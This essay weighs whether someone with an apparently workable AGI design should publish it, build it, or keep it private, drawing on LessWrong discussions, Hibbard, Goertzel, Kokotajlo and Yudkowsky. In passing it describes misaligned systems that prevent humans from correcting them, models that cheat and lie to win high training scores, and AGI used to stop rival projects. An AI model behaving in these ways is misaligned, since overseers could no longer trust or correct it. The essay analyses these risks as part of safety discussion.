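# What to do with an AGI design that might work: publish it, build it safely, or keep it quiet

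## The question and the people who have asked it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Most of the people trying to build one work for large companies, but occasionally someone outside those companies, and sometimes outside the field, comes to believe they have thought of a way to do it. They can publish the idea, try to build a safe version, tell nobody, or tell a few people they trust. The decision is partly moral, because a working AGI could greatly help or harm people who had no say in the matter. It is also strategic, because the effect of a disclosure depends on who else is working on the same thing and how they would respond.

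Around 2020, a programmer called MrLight asked this question in a post titled *Should I do it?* on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. He framed it as a hypothetical, but said in the replies that he was only a few months from finishing. He described a method that would fit into a small program, which would rewrite and improve itself, on any number of problems, until it became an AGI. He said he had written the components and tested them separately, and each had done what he expected. He still had to rewrite them in a faster language, join them together and start the program. He could not promise that anyone would be able to stop it afterwards.

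MrLight saw three options. He could publish the method without the program, as a gift to humanity. He could look for a funder to pay for a secure place to test it, though the funder would then control part of the result. Or he could write the program himself and see what happened. He reasoned that if his 34 years of programming had led him to a dead end, he should publish, because someone would show him the mistake and he could move on. If he was right, he thought he should not publish, because some of the people who dismiss the risk are programmers, and one of them would build the AGI out of curiosity.

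Both halves of this are sensible, but he did not know which half applied to him. He proposed to find out by publishing the design and seeing whether anyone refuted it, but if the design works, publishing it does the damage.

The replies did not help him much. He heard that the design most likely would not work, and that if it did, he would lose control of it and human life would end soon after. He was also advised to run it only on a computer with no network connection, and to show any sign of self-improvement to someone versed in AI safety before connecting it. MrLight answered that he needed too much computing power to use a separate machine, and that no form of isolation would contain an AGI anyway. He said he was already talking to universities and specialists, but none of them could answer the moral question for him.

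### Others who asked

The question is older than his post. In January 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who has written often about AI risk, posted "Advice for AI makers" on LessWrong on behalf of a friend. The friend was about to devote himself to AI programming. He had in effect already chosen to build, and wanted to know only how to make the result safer. Armstrong thought a major success unlikely but asked for advice to pass on.

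Another LessWrong user had an idea for an architecture that combined existing techniques and looked buildable in three to five years, or sooner with serious effort. Before writing it up, they asked whether doing so would be dangerous. They acknowledged that the architecture might well not work, but thought the question was worth asking for anyone in the same position. They were inclined to talk privately with people in AI safety, because they thought it was easier to make a known architecture safe than to prepare for an unknown one.

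A humbler version came in January 2024 from drocta (2024), in *What's the protocol for if a novice has ML ideas that are unlikely to work*. The novice of the title has read some papers, has no practical experience of machine learning and expects the idea to fail. If it did succeed, it would be likelier to make AI systems more powerful than to make them safer. drocta listed five things such a person might do:

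1. say nothing;
2. learn enough to test the idea privately on a small scale and, if it seems to work, take it to an experienced researcher who worries about safety;
3. consult some list of which kinds of improvement are safe to make public;
4. search the literature and then ask a knowledgeable person whether the idea sounds likely to work;
5. reason that if a beginner could think of it, experts already have or soon will, and so go ahead and share it.

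As an example, drocta mentioned a cheap way to lengthen the context window, which is the amount of text a language model can take in at once. drocta shared only the topic, not the idea itself, but that was enough to get a useful reply. A commenter explained that many people had tried to do this with methods that looked plausible on paper but mostly had little effect, and that the methods that helped had mainly made models cheaper to run. This satisfied drocta about the example, but it didn't answer the question of what to do with a design that might work, and nobody in the exchange produced a protocol.

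Another user had an idea for getting current AI systems to deal with the world in a more humanlike way, without a new architecture. The user doubted that an amateur could have found a real advance, but thought it possible enough to hesitate before posting the idea. The user listed options that included posting it, telling a friend closer to AI research, sending an excitable email to MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s), asking the chatbot Claude and doing whatever it advised, spending a week or more on ways to test the idea, and forgetting about it. The user told the friend and then dropped the matter.

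*ICA Simulacra* describes an AGI-like system built around a language model. Its author withheld the description for about a year for fear of "burning timelines", or shortening the time left before AGI arrives. Then ChatGPT appeared, other people proposed, built and tested similar systems, and the author concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep, if there had ever been one. A later piece by the same author, *Alignment of AutoGPT agents*, considers how to make such systems safe. (AutoGPT was an open-source program that had a language model set itself tasks and carry them out in a loop.) Since AutoGPT did not turn out to be an AGI, the year of silence probably averted no catastrophe. The episode suggests that an outsider can hit on an idea that others will want to build, even if the larger claim about it is wrong.

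It is hard to say how many people face some version of this choice. *Raemon's Shortform* estimated that LessWrong was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who reported discovering some emergent process while talking to a chatbot. A tally of the site's posts put the figure at about eight, up from an earlier average of less than one. Few of these people claim to have a design for AGI, so the figure at best indicates how easily a chatbot can now persuade someone that they have found something important. Most of them are wrong, as are most people with AGI designs. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* makes the broader point that most novel scientific ideas are false.

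### What exactly the originator has

A design is the architecture, learning method or algorithm from which someone might build an AGI. The originator is the person or small group who thought of it and believes it may work. MrLight said he had a design and a set of tested parts, but he did not have an AGI.

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines it as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at a level that matches or exceeds that of the most capable people. A less demanding definition requires only rough parity with people on most mental work. A system that met this lower standard would be enough to raise the originator's problem. It would already be very valuable to its owner, who could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

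The idea drocta had was smaller than a design for AGI, but it was capability-relevant, meaning that it would help others build more powerful AI, whether or not it also helped with safety. Every workable AGI design is capability-relevant, but so is a trick that cuts the cost of training by a tenth. Someone with such a trick has the same four options, with lower stakes.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including in situations they did not test. Some of the literature still uses an older term from the early 2000s, Friendly AI, which means an AGI built from the start to act in humanity's interest. An aligned system in the modern sense does what its makers intend, even if they intend something bad. An originator who asks whether a design "can be made safe" may therefore be asking whether anyone could control the system, or whether it would be good for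 the world if they did. A design may also have safer and less safe variants. *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* considers the case in which people know how to build an AGI that nobody can make safe, and in which a safer alternative may require only a small change or may require starting from scratch.

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. However alarming an AGI design looks, publishing it is an information hazard in this sense only if the design works, in which case it may be among the worst there are. The originator cannot tell by their own judgment alone whether it does.

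Bostrom also distinguished kinds of information hazard, which helps to separate three things that discussions of "releasing AGI" tend to conflate. The first is specific data, which can be dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in AI is a trained system's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the system without repeating the training. The second is a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the data. A design is an idea of this kind. Its readers still have to supply the engineering, training data and computing power, and they may fail. The third is a demonstration that something is possible. Bostrom observed that even this can help a rival, because it makes anyone who tries to repeat the result more likely to succeed.

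News that AGI is near is weaker than a demonstration because it may be false, but it may still persuade people to start looking for a design, or to look harder, even if it gives no instructions. For example, MrLight announced in his post that he had a method but kept it to himself. If the forum had believed him, he would have spread the news without revealing the design.

### Four options, and which of them can be undone

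Publishing means putting the design where anyone can read it. Building safely means trying to turn the design into a working system, alone or with a team and a funder, while taking precautions against losing control of it. Non-disclosure means telling nobody, and selective disclosure means telling a few chosen people or organizations and asking them to keep the design private.

These options overlap. Hardly anyone could build an AGI without money and help, so a serious attempt to build one will usually involve some selective disclosure; MrLight's funder would have needed to know something about what the money was for. A person can also publish part of a design, or the thinking about its safety, and hold back the rest. The options can also follow one another. *ICA Simulacra* went from silence to publication. The user with the idea about humanlike interaction went from selective disclosure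 back to silence, though that silence also depended on the friend. Several of drocta's protocols are sequences in which someone looks up or tests the idea, then asks one other person, and only then decides whether to make it public.

The order matters because some options are easier to reverse than others. Someone who has told nobody can still choose any other option. Publication cannot be reversed, because deleting the page does not delete the copies or what readers remember. Telling three people falls in between, since the originator can't make them forget, but if they are discreet the damage stops with them. Sharing only hints with a few advisers limits the risk, but they will probably give bad advice, so getting good advice about the design tends to require revealing it.

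Building an AGI is reversible up to a point. A designer can abandon code that nobody has run, and can probably halt a small test. MrLight expected the early stage to be harmless, with the program only using computing power and developing slowly. If he was also right about the later stage, the program would reach a point after which he could no longer stop it, and he did not explain how he would recognise that point in advance.

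All this makes non-disclosure a natural place to start, though it doesn't settle what to do after that. Waiting also carries a risk, because if someone else has the same idea, the originator may permanently lose the chance to influence anything.

### Where a lone originator stands in late 2026

As of late 2026, a few companies lead the field, with computing budgets far beyond any individual's reach. Their AI systems already do part of the research behind the next ones. A person with an AGI design and a laptop cannot compete with them on equal terms. The design will matter only if it needs so little computing power that a person or small group could make it work, or if a large developer adopts it.

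Whom the originator should fear depends on which of these is true. If a design would run on modest hardware, publication puts it within reach of the curious programmers who worried MrLight, and no company or government could easily keep track of them all. If it needs a vast data centre, those programmers can do little with it for now, and the readers who matter are the few developers who could try it at full scale, perhaps with AI systems doing much of the testing. MrLight never quite settled which case was his. His program was small enough that any hobbyist might have copied it, but it needed more computing power than he could put on a separate machine.

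The answer also changes over time. Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades, and a published design stays public, so a small group may some years later be able to afford to use a design that only a giant company could use this year.

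## The case for publishing the design

Nobody can take back a published design, so the case for publishing has to be strong. Some of its proponents have spent much of their careers on AGI and think it could do harm. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wants AI designs made public partly to stop a small group from using them to rule everyone else. Ben Goertzel, who did much to organise AGI research as a field, builds his own systems in the open. Both write mainly about projects that have code and a team, so their arguments need some adapting for someone with only a design.

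### Finding out that it fails

MrLight had the simplest reason to publish, which was that someone would show him the mistake if he was wrong. People who come up with a design are often wrong about it in ways they can't see. Goertzel recalled an early example in his debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. On a home computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, he wrote AI programs that looked as if they should work but didn't work at all. He concluded that people don't solve problems the way they think they do. Someone who arrived at a design by watching their own thoughts may have made the same mistake, and more thinking will not reveal it.

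Goertzel learned this on his own computer, though, without publishing anything. Publishing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will evaluate the design. Strangers who see many such designs may not bother to read this one, and the originator learns nothing from their silence.

Suppose, for illustration, that one design in a thousand would work. If all thousand originators publish, 999 may save themselves some wasted years, and the other gives a working AGI design to anyone who finds it. Whether this is a good trade depends almost entirely on what happens in that one case, so the other arguments for publishing, which are about designs that work, matter more.

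### More people looking for flaws

One person is unlikely to find every danger in a design that works. Hibbard reached this point in *Open Source AI* (2008) by discussing a dispute over whether an AI can be proved safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI), had proposed looking for a design whose makers could prove that it would stay friendly to people, however much it changed itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg objected that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he needed to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard thought the objection still applied, because an AI has to implement its intentions in the physical world too.

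Hibbard reasoned that if there can be no guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design. He thought they should examine it even if a proof was possible, because mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs that others find after publication, and someone would still have to check that the actual design met the proof's conditions.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt cited Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and said that closed projects find it very hard to get the level of criticism that public code gets. Goertzel argued similarly in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), calling open, decentralised development "technically safer" for much the same reasons that open-source software is often safer than closed software.

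The comparison with open-source software holds better for finding flaws than for fixing them. When someone finds a security flaw in an open-source web server, its maintainers release a patch, and the people who run the server install it because their own servers could be attacked otherwise. Someone who builds an AGI from a published design and ignores a fix endangers everyone else as well, and may not believe the design was flawed.

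Goertzel and Pitt considered an "AGI Nanny", a system at least as intelligent as humans that would watch over humanity and block more dangerous AI until people understood it better. They noted that one team might build the Nanny while another used the same open code to rush to build an AGI that rapidly improved itself. They did not treat this possibility as an objection to open code.

The case for publishing depends heavily on how long the design takes to build. If it needs five years of engineering, critics have that long to find the flaws and persuade people to take them seriously. But if it is as close to finished as MrLight said his was, someone may complete and run it before any good critic has started examining it.

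### Could anyone who can build it have invented it?

One reply to the worry about careless readers is that turning a design into a working AGI would take great skill, and anyone with that much skill could have thought of the design themselves. Publishing the design would therefore not make anyone dangerous who wasn't already.

People who can implement a design may not be able to discover it. Students routinely implement algorithms that took good researchers years to find, and few of those students would have found them alone. A published design also spares its readers the dead ends, which may be most of the work.

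Yudkowsky (2003) gave a further reason for doubt in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He warned that with enough computing power, people who did not understand what they were doing might still get an AI to work by brute force, but that nobody could make it friendly that way. He also said he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves. If he was right, readers of a published design might be able to follow the instructions for building the AGI but not those for keeping it safe. This was one person's judgement, made long before there was anything to test it on. Still, modern developers do get more capable systems by adding computing power without fully understanding how those systems work.

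A better version of the reply is that people who would misuse a published design can seldom build it. Goertzel and Pitt observed that there is already plenty of open knowledge about dangerous technologies, and plenty of terrorist groups, yet the groups make little use of it. They explained that people who join such groups can seldom turn published science into a working system, but admitted they could not say how strong this protection was. It is probably weaker now, because AI coding agents supply some of the missing skill. In his 2026 post *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel says that each generation of these agents already helps to build the next. The protection also doesn't cover a competent company in a hurry, which has the engineers and may have persuaded itself that the warnings do not apply.

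Hibbard accepted that an open design might help malicious and incompetent people, but he argued that benign and competent people must outcompete them and use their own AIs to stop the bad ones. This needs time, which he expected there to be. He thought progress up to the human level would be gradual, so the public would get used to weaker systems first. Perhaps years or decades would then pass before any explosive growth, because a mind has to learn by dealing with the world. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) adds that early human-level AI would need computing resources that few institutions have, so a secret project would be hard to hide, and governments with public support could shut it down.

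The public did get to know weaker systems first, but the long gap afterwards is much less certain. Goertzel, who also favors openness, does not seem to expect one. He told Shapira that a human-level AGI could revise its own code and build new hardware, so progress would speed up once it existed. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that a community of AGIs might be powerless against one member that suddenly outgrew the rest, though the others might still be able to keep their resources from it. If the gap is short, careful builders need to be ahead already when the design comes out, and a lone originator cannot ensure that by publishing it.

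### Power in few hands

Hibbard's main concern in 2008 was political. Experts and officials often act on behalf of people who cannot judge their work, and they may serve their own interests instead. The usual defence is to let people see what they are doing. Hibbard thought that the designers and funders of a superhuman AI would be acting on behalf of all humanity, whether they wanted to or not. He thought they would be strongly tempted to abuse that position, so the public would need to see the design.

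Hibbard argued that the secrecy around nuclear weapons is a poor guide for AGI. Weapons only kill and harm, so the elites who control them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. A selfish elite with a superintelligent AI would gain power by using it and could also use it to stop anyone else from building one. In 2016 he made the point by asking how anyone knows that "Dr. Good", the careful and well-meaning developer in an essay he was answering, really is good.

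Goertzel and Pitt shared this distrust, even of an elite made up of "genuine saints". They warned that however good a secret project's founders are, someone may subvert the leadership, an outside power may take the work by force, or a member may defect for money or after a quarrel. These risks are a serious reason to doubt that secrecy is the safe choice, though they apply much more to a team than to one person who has told nobody.

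The argument with the Singularity Institute began five years before *Open Source AI* and was more about regulation than publication. In its writings on Friendly AI, the institute predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. It also expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get safety right. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He expected individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, to produce the breakthrough ideas, which would then reach wealthy organisations through publication, employment, sale or government seizure. The powerful AIs would run on those organisations' $5 billion computers rather than a researcher's $5,000 one, and would pursue profit or political and military power. He thought only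 a public movement could force regulation on these organisations, with an agency to monitor AI development.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented humanity fairly, so there was nothing to fight over. He listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. One was that everyone's AI would improve at about the same rate, with no sudden leap by the first. Another was that a government official could tell from a design whether it was safe.

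So far the industry looks more like what Hibbard described, with wealthy companies owning the large computers and selling AI as a product. Yudkowsky also seems too quick to claim that there is nothing to fight over, since someone who knows how to give an AI fair values may prefer to give it their own. But his doubt about the official also applies to publication, because if a trained official cannot tell from a design whether it is safe, even a large group of volunteers may not be able to.

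Hibbard's prediction about where ideas go, part of his critique, is awkward for an originator. If the design needs a $5 billion computer, publishing it gives it to the organisations he feared, which could afford to build it. He wanted open designs together with a public movement and a regulator, but one person with a web page can supply only the open design.

### Building AGI in the open in 2026

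Goertzel instead wants to build an AGI that doesn't need the expensive computer. His Hyperon system combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and he intends it to run on networks of ordinary machines with no central owner. He is probably the clearest current example of a researcher who develops a new AGI architecture in the open on principle.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel makes this case by responding to two companies' plans. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the world to be able to pause AI development and verify the pause. Goertzel replies that this works only if AGI requires huge data centres that inspectors can find. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants the United States to lead. He replies that whoever leads, AI capabilities spread to everyone else within months, and that an AI that serves a company or a country does not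 necessarily serve humanity. He had already argued in 2025 that an AGI shaped by many thousands of people is less likely to end up with one narrow and destructive goal, and that frightening people about AGI could push the work underground or into the hands of a small elite.

These arguments don't assume that AGI is safe. Goertzel agreed with Shapira that AI could kill everyone, and said he had tried and so far failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty. He says decentralisation prevents some failures and allows others, and he does not favour companies simply releasing the weights of neural networks that nobody understands. Although he advocates openness, he has also promised a technique for making decentralised AI networks hard for adversaries to copy and use for their own ends. Someone who simply posts a design has no such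 protection.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, granted that the risks were real and that developers were not careful enough. But he rejected getting AGI into the right hands as the answer, because he thinks everyone, himself included, has both good and evil tendencies.

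An originator who wants to publish an AGI design may be able to get funding. *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (Turner, 2026) reports on a nonprofit that offers grants and investments to people who build AGI in the open, because it does not want a handful of corporations to control the future of intelligence. Such funding makes publishing easier, but it is not evidence that publishing is wise.

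Hibbard's and Goertzel's points together make the case for publishing depend on how much computing power the design needs. If it needs an enormous amount, publishing does little to spread power, because few can run it. If it runs on ordinary machines, publishing spreads power widely but leaves no obvious place for anyone to watch or intervene, a point Goertzel himself makes about pauses. The argument from concentrated power is strongest for a design that hundreds of universities and public bodies could afford to run but a lone enthusiast could not. An originator may not know whether their design is of that kind, or how long that would remain true.

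### Time to prepare

Safety researchers can do detailed work only on designs they know about. A method for inspecting a neural network may be useless on a program built some other way. If a new kind of system is coming, seeing the design before anyone runs it would help them.

This is close to what Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. They thought a guarantee of friendliness was out of reach and offered nine ways to improve the odds:

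1. give the AGI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge;
2. teach it ethics through interaction, in stages suited to its development;
3. give it a stable hierarchy of goals;
4. keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved;
5. link it tightly to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and computers connected by the internet;
6. help people with opposed views to reach a real consensus;
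7. create a community of AGIs that support one another;
8. advance the software and the theory of its ethics together;
9. develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

A designer could work on the goal hierarchy or the teaching in private. The items on consensus and the Global Brain need many other people, and the item on theory would benefit from their help.

The argument for the last item is that the same AGI idea takes longer to develop on slow computers with poor tools than on fast ones with good tools. If people start early, progress will be slow enough for the theory of ethics to keep up, but if they wait, careless developers will have the computers and tools to rush ahead. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI was progressing too slowly to outrun the theory.

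The argument for publishing before computing power becomes abundant now counts partly against publishing, because by late 2026 much of that power exists. Someone who publishes a design today gives it to developers who can move fast. If others would find the design anyway, it may still be better for it to come out this year than in five years, when computing will be even cheaper. But if the aim is to let safety researchers prepare, the originator could show the design only to them.

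### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

The most developed recent argument for openness, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), concerns companies rather than individuals. Kokotajlo had previously thought that openness would intensify the race to AGI and that someone who cut corners would win it. He changed his mind, though he said he was not confident.

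He thinks there is a good chance a company will train an AGI before 2030, meaning a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects that, by default, the company would keep it secret for some months while using it to build still more powerful systems, because its leaders would fear that disclosure could bring a public backlash, speed up rivals or lead the government to shut them down. This scenario doesn't apply to someone who has designed an AGI but not built it, since they have no system to hide and no capabilities to report.

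Secrecy would leave a few dozen people to work out whether the AGI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials to decide which of their worries mattered. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to judge whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and he expects the AGI team to calculate less and guess more. The concern applies more strongly to an originator who keeps a design secret, because that person may be the only one checking it.

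From there he predicts that the group would most likely end up with a misaligned AGI that it believed to be aligned. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them, and one such failure in a powerful enough system could be catastrophic. Even if the group succeeded, it would hold unprecedented power and feel tempted to keep it. Both dangers apply to an originator who builds the AGI in secret, or who quietly gives the design to a company that does. Because both require a working AGI, they don't apply to an originator who keeps the design secret and lets nobody build it.

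The last premise is that openness does less harm than Kokotajlo used to think, because rivals are already racing about as hard as they can and spies will tell foreign governments what is happening. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This premise mostly fails for the originator. Rivals may be racing, but they don't have this design, and spies are unlikely to have found an idea that the originator has told nobody about. Publishing it would help rivals go faster.

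Even for companies, some readers thought he had underestimated this cost. One commenter argued that openness about internal results would point rivals in the right direction and help them raise money. Another replied that the better test was how a rule binding every company would change what they all spent on safety. Another objection was that power would still be concentrated in the hands of whoever chose the AGI's goals.

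Kokotajlo also recommends much less than full publication. He wants companies to report what their best systems can do, publish their safety arguments for outsiders to criticise, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He does not want terrorists to have the weights. So his argument gives an originator a good reason not to build in secret, and a reason to demand openness from any company that takes up the design, but not much reason to publish the design itself.

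The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, has published a similar view, that complete secrecy and complete openness both look really bad and that there is more than one way to be open. A company can follow this advice by letting outsiders test a system without showing them how to build it, but an originator has no system to test. They could publish their safety reasoning and withhold the mechanism, but critics could then do little except check whether the reasoning was consistent. They would have to see the design to find out whether the reasoning was true of it.

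## The case for building a safe version oneself

An originator who worries that careless people will find the design may decide that the best protection is to build it first. The argument is that if the design works, someone will build it, and most of the candidates will take too little care, so the first builder should be someone who takes safety seriously. The originator already has the design and worries about safety, and so seems the obvious choice. People have used this "better us than them" argument to justify founding companies as well as private projects.

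### What has to be true

The argument depends on five premises:

1. The design works.
2. The originator is ahead of anyone else who might build it.
3. The lead is long enough for the safety work as well as the building.
4. The originator, and anyone else who controls the project, can be trusted with the result.
5. A safe AGI, once it exists, will protect people from unsafe ones that others build later.

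The argument fails without its last premise, which people seldom mention. A safe AGI in one laboratory does nothing by itself to stop a careless developer from building a dangerous one a year later. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought the first project should aim for the least powerful AGI that could keep the next project from destroying the world. The careful builder must therefore be prepared to use the AGI to stop other people, which is a lot of power to trust anyone with. Yudkowsky later doubted that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could prevent someone else from building an AGI.

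If the design doesn't work, the originator has wasted some years and perhaps a funder's money. The outcome is worse if the design works but the lead is too short. The originator then has a powerful system that nobody has made safe, with rivals close behind, and has done most of the engineering that a thief or a former employee would need.

As an invented example, suppose the design works and would cause a catastrophe 60% of the time if a careless developer built it, but 20% of the time if the originator did. If there is a 90% chance that a careless developer will find the design anyway, leaving it alone carries a 54% risk, so building it is much safer. If the chance is only 30%, the risk of leaving it alone falls to 18%, and building is slightly riskier. The comparison favours building more than it should, because it assumes that the originator's AGI will prevent every later one from causing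 a catastrophe. It also relies on the originator's own estimate of how careful they would be.

### An AGI designer who stopped

Yudkowsky had been in this position himself. He was drawing up proposals for an AGI by 1997, and he kept planning to build one even after he noticed the problem of making it friendly. In late 2002 he looked back at the 1997 proposals and concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they could have killed everyone. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his reaction.

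He had come nowhere near destroying the world, and he thought it would be vain to tell himself otherwise. But he also refused to take comfort in having had no code ready to run, because he had fully intended to write it and run it.

He then stopped preparing to build and admitted that he wasn't ready. This was hard, partly because he lost status. People in the field respected a programmer with code, or at least a start-up that would write some once funded. They didn't respect someone who meant to build an AGI, knew that he couldn't yet, and was trying to work out what he was missing. His new rule was not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. Other designers were going ahead because nobody could prove that their designs would fail, and he thought they were treating their own ignorance as a reason to proceed.

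He also answered the worry that careless rivals would win if he delayed. He realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that even the most careful project in the world could still kill everyone. He suspected that developers who talked about being overtaken could vividly imagine a rival's success in the newspapers, but that the prospect of their own mistake killing billions of people never felt quite real to them. Before 2002, he had himself argued that delay would let careless rivals win.

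This is a good reason to distrust the 20% figure, because someone who can't really imagine failing will underestimate how likely it is. It doesn't refute the comparison with rivals, since a 20% risk is still better than a 54% risk, even if neither is acceptable. Yudkowsky's history is better evidence about the judgement of AGI designers than about the danger of their designs, because his early proposals would probably not have produced an AGI at all.

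Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that did the safety work before building was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, and that skipping the work on friendliness would not speed up a project that planned to launch only an AGI known to be friendly.

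The reply is right about the plan, but it doesn't refute Legg's prediction. If safety takes longer, the careful project loses to a careless one, however sensible its plan. A third reader suggested that Yudkowsky might finish the safety theory as someone else finished the AGI, and the two could be combined. A careful person could then be useful without winning, as long as the winner was willing to use the theory.

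### The Singularity Institute's plan

The Singularity Institute began with the idea that a Friendly AI would exist only if someone built it, and that the institute should be the one to do so. This small nonprofit would have to build a Friendly AI before much larger organisations solved the easier problem of building any working AGI.

By about 2013 the institute no longer expected to manage this. When someone asked online why its design should have a lead over others, a member of the institute answered that it probably wouldn't, though they could try. They also hoped to get to know the people likely to build the first AGI, perhaps 10 to 40 years later, and to share safety research with them. The institute decided case by case what to keep secret. It discussed low-risk questions in public, but Yudkowsky and a few colleagues were about to meet to decide whether to publish one particular piece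 of progress. (It adopted a stricter policy after it became MIRI.)

Some supporters of this approach also discussed whether outsiders should inspect a finished AI before anyone switched it on. One saw the value of having many people check it but favored secrecy, fearing that news of a nearly complete AI would attract spies and officials who didn't understand it. Someone building alone would face the same choice at a dangerous point, with a system ready to run that nobody else had checked.

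Yudkowsky did not encourage individuals to try. When Armstrong asked in 2010 for advice for his friend, Yudkowsky replied that the task needed several exceptional people working for decades. If that was even roughly right, the originator of a design can't do all the safety work before being overtaken. Most of it has to exist already, so that they can use their lead time to apply it to their particular system.

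It is doubtful that enough is known about how to make an AGI safe. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training AI systems to behave as people want. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he explains that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. An originator with a very different design might avoid these problems, but would have to find out what new ones it had.

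### What a project would need

Yudkowsky used to complain that there was no AGI project a well-meaning researcher could join. In November 2017, after a researcher asked him what a good one would look like, he wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which lists trustworthy command, closure, operational security, commitment to the common good, alignment mindset and resources. He described several levels of performance for each, from "token" upwards, but tended to think of a project as either adequate or not.

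**Trustworthy command** concerns who controls the project, in practice as well as in law. At the adequate level, everyone up to the last board member understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board would not object to the technical leaders being ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the world. A person with a laptop has no board to worry about, but nobody to overrule them if their own judgment fails. A funded company has directors and investors, and few investors who had put in billions of dollars would agree to let an engineer erase what they had paid for.

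**Closure** is the ability to keep ideas inside the project by default. A person working alone can do this by not talking. It is harder in a company, because researchers like to publish and many people may handle an idea. Yudkowsky described projects where people are allowed to keep a discovery to themselves, but someone always remarks that a similar idea will appear in six months anyway and treats their caution as arrogance. In a project with adequate closure, everyone agrees with the secrecy, and only those who need a piece of information have it.

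**Operational security** means protection against theft. Yudkowsky rated it middling if "your little brother" couldn't steal the work, and adequate if a major government couldn't take it unnoticed without an unusual effort. Adequate security requires screened staff and guarded servers with no outside connection. A lone originator has none of this and relies on nobody being interested. That may work well for a time, but a laptop is probably too weak to run the system. Once the originator rents computing power, or uses a coding agent that runs on a company's servers, other people hold a copy of the code. Yudkowsky ruled out running an AGI on Amazon's cloud.

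A company can pay for guards, but it also has more people who might betray it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #190* (October 2026) that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

**Commitment to the common good** has to be credible. Yudkowsky wanted a project to aim in the long run at something like "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the short run, he wanted it to put not destroying humanity first and to hold back from much that seemed to it a good idea. A single person may be sincere about this but can't prove it, whereas a company can write the commitment into its charter, and outsiders can at least compare that with what the company does.

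**Alignment mindset** was the dimension Yudkowsky thought hardest. A project needs someone who can see deep flaws before they cause a disaster and invent new measures against them, and who has enough authority to make the project adopt those measures. As in 2003, he doubted that written advice could replace such a person. People without the skill can't easily recognise it in others, so a rich company may hire the wrong expert and feel reassured. The originator has the same trouble judging themselves. Having an idea for an AGI is no sign of this skill, and Yudkowsky himself had such ideas years before he became cautious.

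**Resources** include computing power, researchers and private insights. Together they should put the project at least a year ahead of less cautious ones, or two years at the adequate level. He expected that for a year or more, the AGI could run but nobody could align it well enough to use it for the one task of preventing disaster. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safety measures and run it at full power. Even if only the key ideas leaked, he thought others could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. A person with a laptop has only the design, and a large company with the other resources has rivals that have them too.

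The lone originator does best on closure and freedom from other people's control, and worst on resources and security. Raising money improves resources but brings in people who weaken the rest. Joining an established company has the same problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, the combined project is only as closed as the looser one.

His list is demanding because he assumed that alignment is extremely hard and that a single leak could end the world. Someone who thinks alignment is easier can reasonably accept a lower standard, but would fail his test for the right mindset, so an originator can't use the list to settle that disagreement. He also wrote it before large language models became the main route to powerful AI. The parts about boards, secrets and theft have aged better than his assessments of particular companies.

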